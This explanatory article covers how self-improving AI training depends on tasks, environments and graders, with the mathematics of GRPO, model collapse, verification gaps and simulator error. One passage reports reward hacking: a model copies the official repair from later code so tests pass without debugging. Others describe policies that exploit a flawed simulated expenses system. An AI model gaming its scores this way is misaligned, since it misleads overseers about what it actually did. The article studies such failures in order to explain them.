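# How self-improving AI depends on training data and environments

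## What a self-improving system takes from outside itself

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself, most often by training on its own attempts after they have been scored. The idea is decades old and had an early success in board games. It is now central to how the leading AI companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them were from 2026.

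A self-improving system is only partly self-reliant. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the last. The paper adds that outside verifiers, teacher models and automatic evaluators may take part. Chen and colleagues define "better" as better according to some evaluator. That evaluator can be the model itself, so neither definition specifies how much must come from outside. The amount differs from system to system and is easiest to see by following one round of training.

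### One turn of the loop

In a self-improvement loop, a model gets a task, attempts it, receives a score and is updated on the result. For example, the task might be to fix a bug that makes one of a project's automatic tests fail. The language model works in the project's repository, the folder in which programmers keep its code and history. It reads files, edits them and runs the code. A script then reruns the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps of successful attempts more likely. The changed model then goes on to the next bug.

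Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They use the same kind of repository to distinguish an environment, a task and a grader. The environment is whatever determines the consequences of the model's actions, which here means the operating system, the files and the tools for running code. A task is a goal within an environment, here "make the failing test pass", and a way to score attempts at it. The grader is the program, model or person that does the scoring, here the script that runs the tests.

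Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, defines an environment more formally. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe an environment by its possible states, the available actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that gives the score. Their definition includes the reward in the environment, but keeping the grader separate is more useful here because code can run exactly as it would in real life while the tests check for the wrong thing.

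A self-improving system can get its tasks, the consequences of its actions and its scores from the outside world. In the repository, all three come from outside. A user reported the bug, the computer determines what the edited code does, and a programmer wrote the tests. Other systems produce part of this themselves and tie the rest to something the model in training does not control, such as code execution or a document. That tie is called grounding.

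*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, gives a good example of such a mixture, a grader built by a model and checked against human work. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The engineers threw out any test that people's correct submissions failed. From the rest, they kept the tests that caught mistakes in people's incorrect submissions.

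### What four families of method need

Self-improvement methods differ considerably in where they rely on something outside the system. In game self-play, a system serves as its own opponent. AlphaZero learned this way and was given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). *DeepSeek-R1* uses reinforcement learning on questions whose final answers a program can check. In language-model self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both roles and used Python to check the results.

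Program search instead improves a store of programs and leaves the language model unchanged. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search system, language models propose changes to existing programs, an evaluator scores the changed versions, and the best go into the store to be changed further. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer starts the process by supplying instructions, a first program and the evaluator.

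| Family | Tasks | Consequences of actions | Scores | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game self-play (AlphaZero) | Positions that arise in its own games | Rules of the game | Rules of the game | Random weights |
| Checkable answers (DeepSeek-R1) | Mostly exam and contest questions, reported bugs | Few: the model writes an answer and stops | Reference answers, test cases | Model pretrained on web pages and books |
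| Language-model self-play (Absolute Zero) | The model's own proposals, after a check in Python | Python | Python | Pretrained model |
| Program search (AlphaEvolve) | The user's problem statement | Running the program | The user's evaluator | The user's first program, pretrained models |

Two of the four families make their own tasks, but none makes its own scores. The items in the table also require very different amounts of work. The rules of chess fit on a page and never need revision. An AlphaEvolve evaluator may be short too, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

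Chen and colleagues rank scoring signals, with formal verifiers, which check every step of a proof, at the top and a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. In their reading of the literature, systems with higher-ranked signals have demonstrated stronger self-improvement. This pattern may simply reflect that researchers work most where good checkers already exist. But it fits how the update works, since a loop can only reinforce the outputs that its scores favor.

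### Why the difficulty of a task matters

A correct grader is still not enough for learning. The reason lies in the update, and the method used for DeepSeek-R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows it in a few lines of arithmetic. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The training software then gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

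A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely.

If the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds once, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training reinforces the working repair seven times as strongly as it discourages any single failure. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the task even though the grader judged every attempt correctly.

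Blank groups are common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of five sizes on mathematics problems and found that blank groups left 28–45% of training batches with no signal. The share of blank groups early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs. Some of that link must come from differences between runs in model size and problem difficulty, since a weak model on hard problems would finish with low accuracy anyway.

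The chance that every attempt in a group fails depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that the grader accepts. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, the formula that *I-SDPO* (2026) uses. At a pass rate of 2%, about the lowest that Barber and Denain's interviewees said they want in a task, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73%. The larger group uses eight times as many attempts, and a success still takes 50 attempts on average. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it takes 1,000. Rare successes are also a poor guide for training because, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out, the update then depends on one or two attempts that happened to work.

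A moderate average success rate can hide how few problems are moderately difficult for a model. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a model on school-level word problems that it answered correctly about a third of the time. In the sampled attempts, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems, always solved 22.5%, and solved the remaining 20% only some of the time.

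Engineers deal with this in several ways. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) discards tasks on which every attempt got the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) spends more attempts on harder tasks so that fewer of them drop out. Nie and colleagues replaced the group comparison with a fixed score of +1 for every success and −1 for every failure, so that a group of eight failures still makes those eight answers less likely. With four attempts per problem, their method reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the usual group comparison and 25.5% before training. With eight attempts, the two methods were much closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%.

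So better engineering can recover the part of the signal lost to the update rule and small groups, but not the rest. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, the average update from a group of failures depends on how much a small change to the model would alter its pass rate, and that sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the pass rate does. Consistent with this, they measured an 11.9 percentage point rise in the chance that a single answer was right, but only a 2.2 point rise in the chance that at least one of a hundred answers was right. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

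A model can therefore learn from a task by trial and error only when the task is near its own level. Training the model to imitate a worked solution avoids this limit. Barber and Denain note that one good example is enough for such training, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ. But someone or something has to produce the example, so this method replaces one outside input with another. The model's level also rises as it trains, so a fixed set of tasks loses its usefulness even if every task is sound.

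### Shortage and skew

A company that says it lacks data may therefore lack quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, credits Herbie Bradley with this division. More quantity means more of the same data, such as additional coding environments at the present difficulty. Higher quality means data for the same skills at a higher standard, such as harder coding environments or expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics. Coverage is the range of situations and skills in the data. Records of how to operate factory machines would add coverage, and so would recordings of an analyst building a financial model if the existing data held only finished spreadsheets.

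It matters which of these is missing because of how the update is calculated. Adding ten thousand bugs that a model already repairs every time increases the quantity of data, but it produces ten thousand groups of attempts with identical rewards, which give the model nothing to learn from.

Data can also be plentiful but skewed, in which case adding more of it does not help. The skew may be in the tasks, the consequences of actions, or the scores.

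The mix of training tasks is skewed when some subjects are easier to turn into tasks than others. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that mathematics and coding tasks are the most plentiful because they came first. The mix also depends on what can be graded. The training set in *DeepSeek-R1* held 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real projects, but no mathematical proofs, because the company found their correctness hard to determine. (Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs step by step, can now grade them.) The training software can also skew the mix. *Reinforce-Ada* argues that discarding uniform groups narrows training to tasks of medium difficulty.

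A model's actions have the wrong consequences in training when the environment lacks fidelity, meaning that it responds differently from the real system. Companies often train models on copies of websites and business software, and a researcher at one AI company told Barber and Denain that many of these copies are too buggy to be useful. If the copy of an expenses system accepts a form with a missing receipt, a model can learn to leave the receipt out. The grader may be working correctly in this case, since the form did go through.

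Wrong scores usually lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a repository often contains later versions of the same code, and a model that opens one can copy the official repair. The tests pass and the attempt earns a 1, although the model did no debugging. Graders that are themselves trained models are especially vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks and used them for helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

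Each fault needs its own repair: a different mix of tasks, a more faithful environment or a stricter grader. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but few researchers have worked out how to measure diversity or fidelity. A company is therefore more likely to notice a broken test than a subject missing from the tasks or an environment that differs in some rare case from the system it copies.

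Several kinds of evidence, which differ in strength, bear on how far such faults hold back self-improving AI. Theorems show what must happen if their assumptions hold, but in practice they may not. Controlled experiments change one input at a time, usually on models much smaller than the leading ones. What AI companies buy and build shows what they believe they lack. Case histories, from board games to hospitals, come from full-scale systems but seldom allow a clean comparison. Forecasts extrapolate from all of this evidence to AI that does not exist yet.

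## Theory: when a system learns only from its own output

In a closed loop, a system writes its own tasks, attempts them, scores its attempts and trains on the results, with no outside input after the first round. Theory puts a firm limit on what such a system can learn. It also shows that the system can improve a good deal within that limit, or lose what it started with, depending on how it selects its training data.

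### What a closed loop cannot learn

The limit concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much Y reveals about X. Suppose a factory valve is equally likely to be open or shut, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its state. A model trained on an accurate maintenance log has that bit of information, while a model trained without any record of the valve has none. If the second model writes a million reports about the valve and trains on them, it may become very confident that the valve is open, but its chance of being right is still one half.

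The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If a process makes Z from Y alone, perhaps with random choices that have nothing to do with X, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this rule to self-improvement. Let P(t) be the model's weights at round t and X the capability that training aims at. The model generates data from P(t), and training turns the old weights and those data into P(t+1). Everything in the new weights then comes from the old weights or from chance, so

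I(P(t+1); X) ≤ I(P(t); X)

The paper calls this result generative containment. The proof assumes only that neither generation nor training uses any signal about X beyond the weights. It does not depend on the model's size, architecture or training algorithm, so the result holds for every closed loop.

The assumption fails as soon as anything outside contributes, whether a new document or the result of a test that the model did not write. The inequality therefore does not apply to many systems called self-improving. Wang and colleagues' leading example is a 15-round run of a method called R-Zero, in which accuracy peaked at round 4 and then fell. That run compared answers with the correct ones, so containment cannot by itself explain the decline. The inequality limits how much information about X the weights can contain, but not how well the model uses that information, so it does not imply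 that a closed loop must stall or get worse.

### What computation can add

AlphaZero received only the rules of chess and still learned to play better than any human. In the sense of information theory, those rules already contain everything there is to know about good moves, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them. In practice, though, nobody can find the best move just by reading the rules.

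Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They instead give the observer a time limit. Among programs that run within the limit, they look for the one that allows the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure this observer can extract. The unpredicted remainder looks random to the observer, even if an observer with more computing power could predict it. Computation alone can increase both the epiplexity and the remainder.

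But it does not always produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. Under one rule they soon predicted it as well as possible, and under another they made no progress. Under a third they improved slowly throughout training, because the rule produced patterns that were complicated but partly predictable. The three rules are almost equally simple and took the same computation to run. A system that generates its own data can therefore use a lot of computing power on material that is trivial or impossible to predict. Finzi and colleagues also note that even high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task.

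A simpler example comes from Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. It amounts to a search for a prize in one of n boxes by someone with time to open only b of them. On average the search yields

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

With 1,024 boxes, opening none yields no information, opening half yields 5.5 bits, and opening all of them yields the full 10. The searcher gains access to the boxes' contents without changing them.

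A closed loop can therefore discover only answers that follow from what it already has. The best move in a chess position, the truth of many mathematical statements and the output of a given program all follow from rules that a model can store. Whether a new drug helps patients does not follow from such rules, so computation cannot replace a clinical trial. Most practical skills involve both kinds of question. In programming, for example, a model can find a contradiction in code on its own, but it needs outside information to learn that the customer wanted a different feature.

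### Judging better than answering

Computation also needs a direction. Suppose a new model trains simply to imitate the old model's outputs. If Q is the old model's distribution over outputs and R the new one's, the expected training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of the old model's outputs, is fixed. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between Q and R and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible student is therefore an exact copy of the old model, as Zenil and colleagues point out. A student can surpass the old model only if the loop favours some outputs over others.

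A model can improve by learning from its own output if it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues named this difference the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024). It is the quality of the answers a model keeps after checking its own output, minus the quality of its answers before the check. Such gaps are plausible because many things are easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some time, but confirming that 89 × 97 is right takes a few seconds.

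Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones when it checks them. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. Training on the accepted answers moves the model's accuracy from 40% towards 64%. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the accepted set would still be 40% right and filtering would not help. The gain is consistent with generative containment because the ability to judge answers was already in the weights, and training only transfers it to producing them.

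If the acceptance rates stayed constant, a second round would reach 83% and a third 93%. Blind spots prevent this, because wrong answers that the model always accepts pass every filter and become more common with each round. A closed loop therefore drifts towards the answers the model accepts, including wrong ones.

The gap can even be negative, which means that filtering makes the model's answers worse. *Mind the Gap* measured it on school-level word problems for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 language models. With a multiple-choice check, the gap was +7.46% for the model with 7 billion parameters and −6.09% for the one with 14 billion. When the larger model instead reasoned step by step before giving a yes-or-no verdict, its gap rose to +1.79%. The gap therefore does not reliably grow with model size, and a better way of asking for the verdict can make the loop useful when it otherwise would not be.

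Small models also have trouble using their own feedback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model often revised correct solutions into incorrect ones. A 4-billion-parameter model improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, but it could not progress to six or eight characters without correct answers from outside. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to what a perfect judge would achieve. The paper adds that other researchers have improved models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold probably varies with the subject and the model family.

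### Where the gap stops driving improvement

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into equations. They track two uncertainties. The solver's uncertainty, Us, is low when the model gives high probability to its own ordinary answers. The verifier's uncertainty, Uv, is the same measure for the answer that the model picks after scoring several attempts. The difference G = Us − Uv is the gap, and it supplies a drive E that lowers both:

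dUs/dt = −αE  
dUv/dt = −βE  
E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that differ from one model and dataset to another. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), and the solution is

G(t) = b/k + (G(0) − b/k) × e^(−k(α−β)t)

The gap shrinks quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Improvement stops when the gap reaches b/k, where the drive is zero. By then the solver's uncertainty has fallen by α/(α − β) × (G(0) − b/k), so a model that starts with a larger gap gains more.

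For instance, suppose Us starts at 1.0 and Uv at 0.6, with α = 2, β = 1, k = 1 and b = 0.1. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1, with the solver ending at 0.4 and the verifier at 0.3. The solver finishes below the verifier's starting point of 0.6. In these equations, the model's original skill as a judge does not limit the solver, because judging improves too.

That last feature is an assumption. The equations require the verifier to start ahead, the solver to improve faster and neither ever to get worse, so they cannot reproduce R-Zero's rise and later fall. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning that they chose equations to describe the curves and did not derive them from how neural networks train. The leftover gap b/k results from replacing the true relation between the drive and the gap with a straight line. Under the original assumption, the drive disappears only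 when the gap does.

Over ten passes of training on mathematics problems, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. This is not a severe test of the theory, because the training minimises Uv directly and many curves that flatten out would fit ten points. The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence. On the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, accuracy went from 30.3% to 45.1% with no outside answers.

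In this framework, outside data help by improving the verifier, which widens the gap again. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's chosen answers with those of DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. On MATH, this raised accuracy over pure self-improvement by an average of 1.2 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. On easier word problems, Llama's accuracy fell by 0.8 points from the 88.7% it had reached alone. Outside answers help only when they are better than the ones the model would have picked.

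The equations also predict that results depend on the total amount of outside data and hardly at all on when it is used. Three of the four tests fit this prediction, with differences of about one point or less between early and late use. In the fourth, Llama on MATH, early use beat late use by 2.2 points, about two-thirds of the average gain from using outside data at all.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

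A system that trains on all of its own output, with nothing to judge the quality, can get worse. This loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds is called model collapse. It became a prominent worry in 2023 and 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues showed that the rare parts of the original data disappear first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) studies how fast collapse happens in cases simple enough to solve exactly.

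The simplest is a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples and call their average m. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. That curve has mean m, and its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from m. The distance from the true mean splits into two parts:

average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − μ)²

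On average, the left side is σ² and the last term is σ²/n, the variance of a mean of n samples. The fitted variance is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ² on average, which is slightly too small because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean.

Each later round draws n new samples from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and fits again, which multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. The other 63% has turned into error in the mean, which moves a little each round and is never corrected. A few runs that keep much more variance raise the 37% average, so most runs end below it, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

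Maximum likelihood estimates variance by dividing by n. Dividing by n − 1 instead removes the average loss of variance, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original variance. No unbiased formula prevents this collapse, because it comes from the accumulation of random changes.

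However, the standard deviation shrinks slowly. With n samples per round, it takes on the order of n rounds to vanish, so a loop with a million samples per round would need about a million rounds. Similarly, a word that occurs λ times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After 100 rounds, a word that began with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive, but the formula guarantees only about a 10% chance for one that began with 10. These calculations assume nearly ideal fitting. Neural networks add their own errors, so the results are a better guide to which content is most at risk than to how soon a language model would lose it.

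### Why keeping the original data changes the result

The recipe above discards all earlier data each round, which is unnecessary. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection and compared three recipes in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. When each model trained only on its predecessor's output, test error grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When the dataset also grew each round but still came entirely from the latest model, error grew only logarithmically. When the original data and every later batch were kept, error stayed below a fixed limit.

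The bell curve shows why. If each round adds n generated samples to a growing pool, the newest batch is 1/t of the pool at round t, so its sampling error adds at most σ²/(n t²) to the variance of the fitted mean. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total stays below 1.65σ²/n after any number of rounds. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a slightly looser limit of 2σ²/n for batches of any size. With 100 original samples, the expected loss of variance is therefore at most 2% after any number of rounds, compared with 63% after 100 rounds if each batch replaces the previous one.

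But accumulation only prevents damage; it never removes the error left by the first 100 real samples, just as generative containment requires. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, so part of the dispute between the 2024 papers is about what the word means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term for a model that does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard the accumulating loop collapses too, because 100 batches of real samples would have cut the squared error to a hundredth of what one batch leaves, whereas adding 99 generated batches to the first real one doesn't reduce it.

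A steady supply of new real data does bring improvement, even if nobody can tell it from the generated kind. Turgeman and Tirer study a pool that grows by mixed batches, roughly as scrapes of the web do. They prove that the fitted curve approaches the true one exactly when this sum is infinite:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool)

Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough for the guarantee to hold, but the guarantee gives little information about the error after a realistic number of rounds. If at least half of each batch is real, halving the squared error requires about doubling the total number of rounds. At 10% real data, the recursion implies multiplying the total by 32, and at 1% by about 10¹⁵.

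Such conditions depend on the mathematical model used to derive them. With equal batches in Turgeman and Tirer's pool, a share of real data that falls as 1/t is too small. Almost the same schedule is enough in a model by Zenil and colleagues, where each new distribution is a weighted average of the old one and the true one. Replacing the data each round does not always cause collapse either. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that a bell curve keeps some variance if the number of samples per round grows faster than linearly, but that the error grows without limit under the replacement recipe it studies for linear regression. Collapse is therefore inevitable under only some recipes for training on synthetic data alone, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable for models trained this way. Generative containment, however, holds for all closed loops.

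Bounded average error can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on word problems after the model was trained on accumulated synthetic data. The model improved at skills where it was already strong but got worse at those where it was weak.

### How outside verification makes synthetic data useful

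Keeping old data stabilizes a self-training loop, and an outside verifier can improve the model even when the model writes every answer. Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyze this for linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. A first model, fitted to real data, has slightly wrong coefficients. It generates answers to new questions, with random noise added. An oracle that knows the truth accepts each answer within δ of the correct value, and a second model trains on the accepted answers. The oracle's only output is yes or no.

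An example with a single number shows why this works. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 11, and its answers vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of 2. The oracle accepts any answer between 9 and 11. About a third of the answers pass, and their average is 10.08. One round has removed most of the error even though the model wrote every answer, because the oracle's verdicts added information, at most one bit about the true value per verdict.

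Without the noise, the model would answer 11 every time and learn nothing from the verdicts, much as a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical scores. Sheen and Zhou find that some noise lowers the final error, but too much raises it. When the noise is small compared with the first model's errors, the verifier mostly accepts questions that model already got right, so training on them changes little.

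A stricter check can increase error because it leaves fewer samples to train on. This effect is clearest when training updates only some of the coefficients and freezes the rest, as some methods of adapting language models do to save compute. Errors in the frozen coefficients then act as extra noise in the accepted data, and a small sample averages that noise out poorly. As the check tightens, the error first falls and then rises.

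When training updates all the coefficients, the process can repeat. If δ is small compared with the noise and enough answers pass, each round shrinks what remains of the initial error by a roughly constant factor. If δ is large, nearly everything passes and that error cannot fall quickly. These results assume that the oracle never errs. If its window were wrongly centred on 10.5, the loop would converge to 10.5 just as fast.

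## Theory: when the environment or the data is wrong

An outside input helps a self-improving system only if it is right. Theory gives ways to measure skew in the consequences of actions, the data and the scores. It also shows that training can increase this skew, because maximizing a score favours any error that raises it.

### How simulator errors grow with the length of a task

Developers often train a system in a simulator because real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. The simulation lemma limits how far the simulator can misjudge a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Let V be the total reward that the policy earns on average in the real environment and V̂ the total it earns in the simulator. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a form of the lemma for tasks of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In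 slightly simplified notation it is

|V − V̂| ≤ ρH + εH(H − 1)/2

Here ρ is the largest error in the reward for any step, and ε is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state. For example, ε is 0.01 if the simulator's worst mistake is to give a 1% chance of success to a login that always fails.

Reward errors add up, so their effect is proportional to the length of the task. Errors about what happens next do more damage, because an error at step 5 puts the system in the wrong situation for every later step. Doubling the length of the task doubles both the number of chances for such an error and the average number of later steps each one affects, so this part of the bound grows about fourfold. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are the less serious of the two.

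Suppose a simulator has a 1% chance of departing from reality at each step. The probability that an attempt stays faithful throughout is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, for 20 steps, but 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, for 200 steps. For 90% of 200-step attempts to stay faithful, the chance per step would have to fall to about 0.05%.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the damage in long tasks, because it counts new departures in runs that have already left reality. When the simulator's rewards are correct, their replacement for the right-hand side is

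H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε

With ε = 0.01, the two bounds nearly agree at 20 steps, at 1.9 and 1.8 points of reward. At 200 steps, the old bound allows an error of 199 points out of a possible 200, which rules out almost nothing, while the new one allows 113. The new bound can't be tightened in general, because the error exactly equals it for a machine that never breaks in the simulator but in reality has a 1% chance per step of breaking for good. Simulator errors are easier to recover from in many real tasks. For example, a coding agent that gets an unrealistic error message can often run the command again.

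### Why training makes simulator errors worse

The lemma takes the policy as given, whereas training selects a policy because it scores well in the simulator. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 plans. The simulator scores 990 of them correctly and wrongly gives the other ten a perfect score. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of those ten. But if no other plan earns a perfect score, the highest-scoring plan must be one of them.

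Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about single steps. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step, which the policy then learns to repeat. In Lobel and Parr's analysis, the policy that is best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overrate its own best policy and underrate the truly best one.

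*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect simulator can avoid this problem. The paper calls a simulator exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of at least two policies. The flawed copy of an expenses system is exploitable because a policy that leaves out receipts to save time does better there than one that attaches every receipt, but does worse in the real system.

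The paper proves that, unless all policies are equally good in the simulator or in reality, either the policies rank in exactly the same order in both or at least one pair is reversed. The proof covers policies that can vary continuously, as a neural network's action probabilities can, and it still applies if only nearly optimal policies are considered. It does not show that training will find the reversed pair or that the reversal is large.

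A weaker guarantee is possible. Suppose a developer accepts reversals as long as the two policies differ by no more than τ points of reward in at least one of the two settings. The paper shows that no larger reversal exists if the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that carry weight in training, is below

√(τ/ε)

With ε = 0.01 and τ = 1 (the full reward for one step), the safe horizon is 10 steps. A safe horizon of 100 steps would require a simulator 100 times as accurate.

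However, a simulator does not have to be realistic in every detail. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the scene badly, but it is perfect for training if the static never affects the outcome. Accuracy matters in situations that the policy reaches and where a mistake would change its score, so average prediction error is a poor measure of a simulator's quality.

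### What fixed records can teach

Some systems learn from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. How much they can learn depends on coverage. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) measures it with a ratio:

C = the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is how often the new policy would be in situation s and take action a, and μ(s, a) is how often that pair appears in the records. Suppose a factory's logs show an operator opening a relief valve at high pressure in 0.1% of entries, and a better policy would do so in 2%. The ratio d/μ is then 20. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of records that is enough to get within a given distance of the best policy is proportional to C.

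If the operators never opened the valve, the ratio is infinite. According to the survey, no algorithm can then guarantee a better result than the operators achieved. More logs from the same operators do not help, though the system may still improve in situations the logs cover. Hospital records have the same kind of gap when doctors never gave a drug to a certain group of patients.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that earlier theory required the data to cover every possible policy, while newer results require the data to cover only the best one. Records of an expert at work easily meet the newer condition, and in that case simply imitating the expert may be enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate C exactly from the data, because it depends on the unknown best policy. A developer can estimate how well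 the records cover a proposed policy, but may not know which missing situation matters.

When a language model trains on its own attempts, its coverage depends on what it can already do. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines this coverage as the probability the model gives to good answers. The paper shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of methods such as best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the best. Reinforcement learning also depends on coverage, because the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training with one score at the end of each attempt failed to teach behaviour that the original model almost never produced.

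### Training on one's own successes

A loop can distort its own data even if its tasks are balanced and its grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two task types, with pass rates of 40% and 4%. If it trains on its successful attempts, the next training set contains 40 examples of the easier type and four of the harder one, so 91% of the examples are of the easier type. If training then raises the pass rates to 60% and 5%, the ratio of easier to harder examples grows from 10 to 12.

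The size of the skew depends on the update rule. Imitation gives every success the same weight, while GRPO gives rare successes more. If each set of 100 attempts forms one GRPO group, a success has an advantage of 1.22 on the easier type and 4.90 on the harder one. The total push from successes is then 2.5 times as large for the easier type, compared with ten times under imitation.

*DART-Math* (2024) found this skew in a synthetic dataset with several answers to each question from the MATH collection. Keeping only correct answers had cut the share of the hardest questions by about half. Variety within a subject can shrink too. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024), self-generated solutions were shorter than the original ones and less often unusual. This resembles model collapse, but it comes from selecting successes, so it would happen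 even with unlimited samples.

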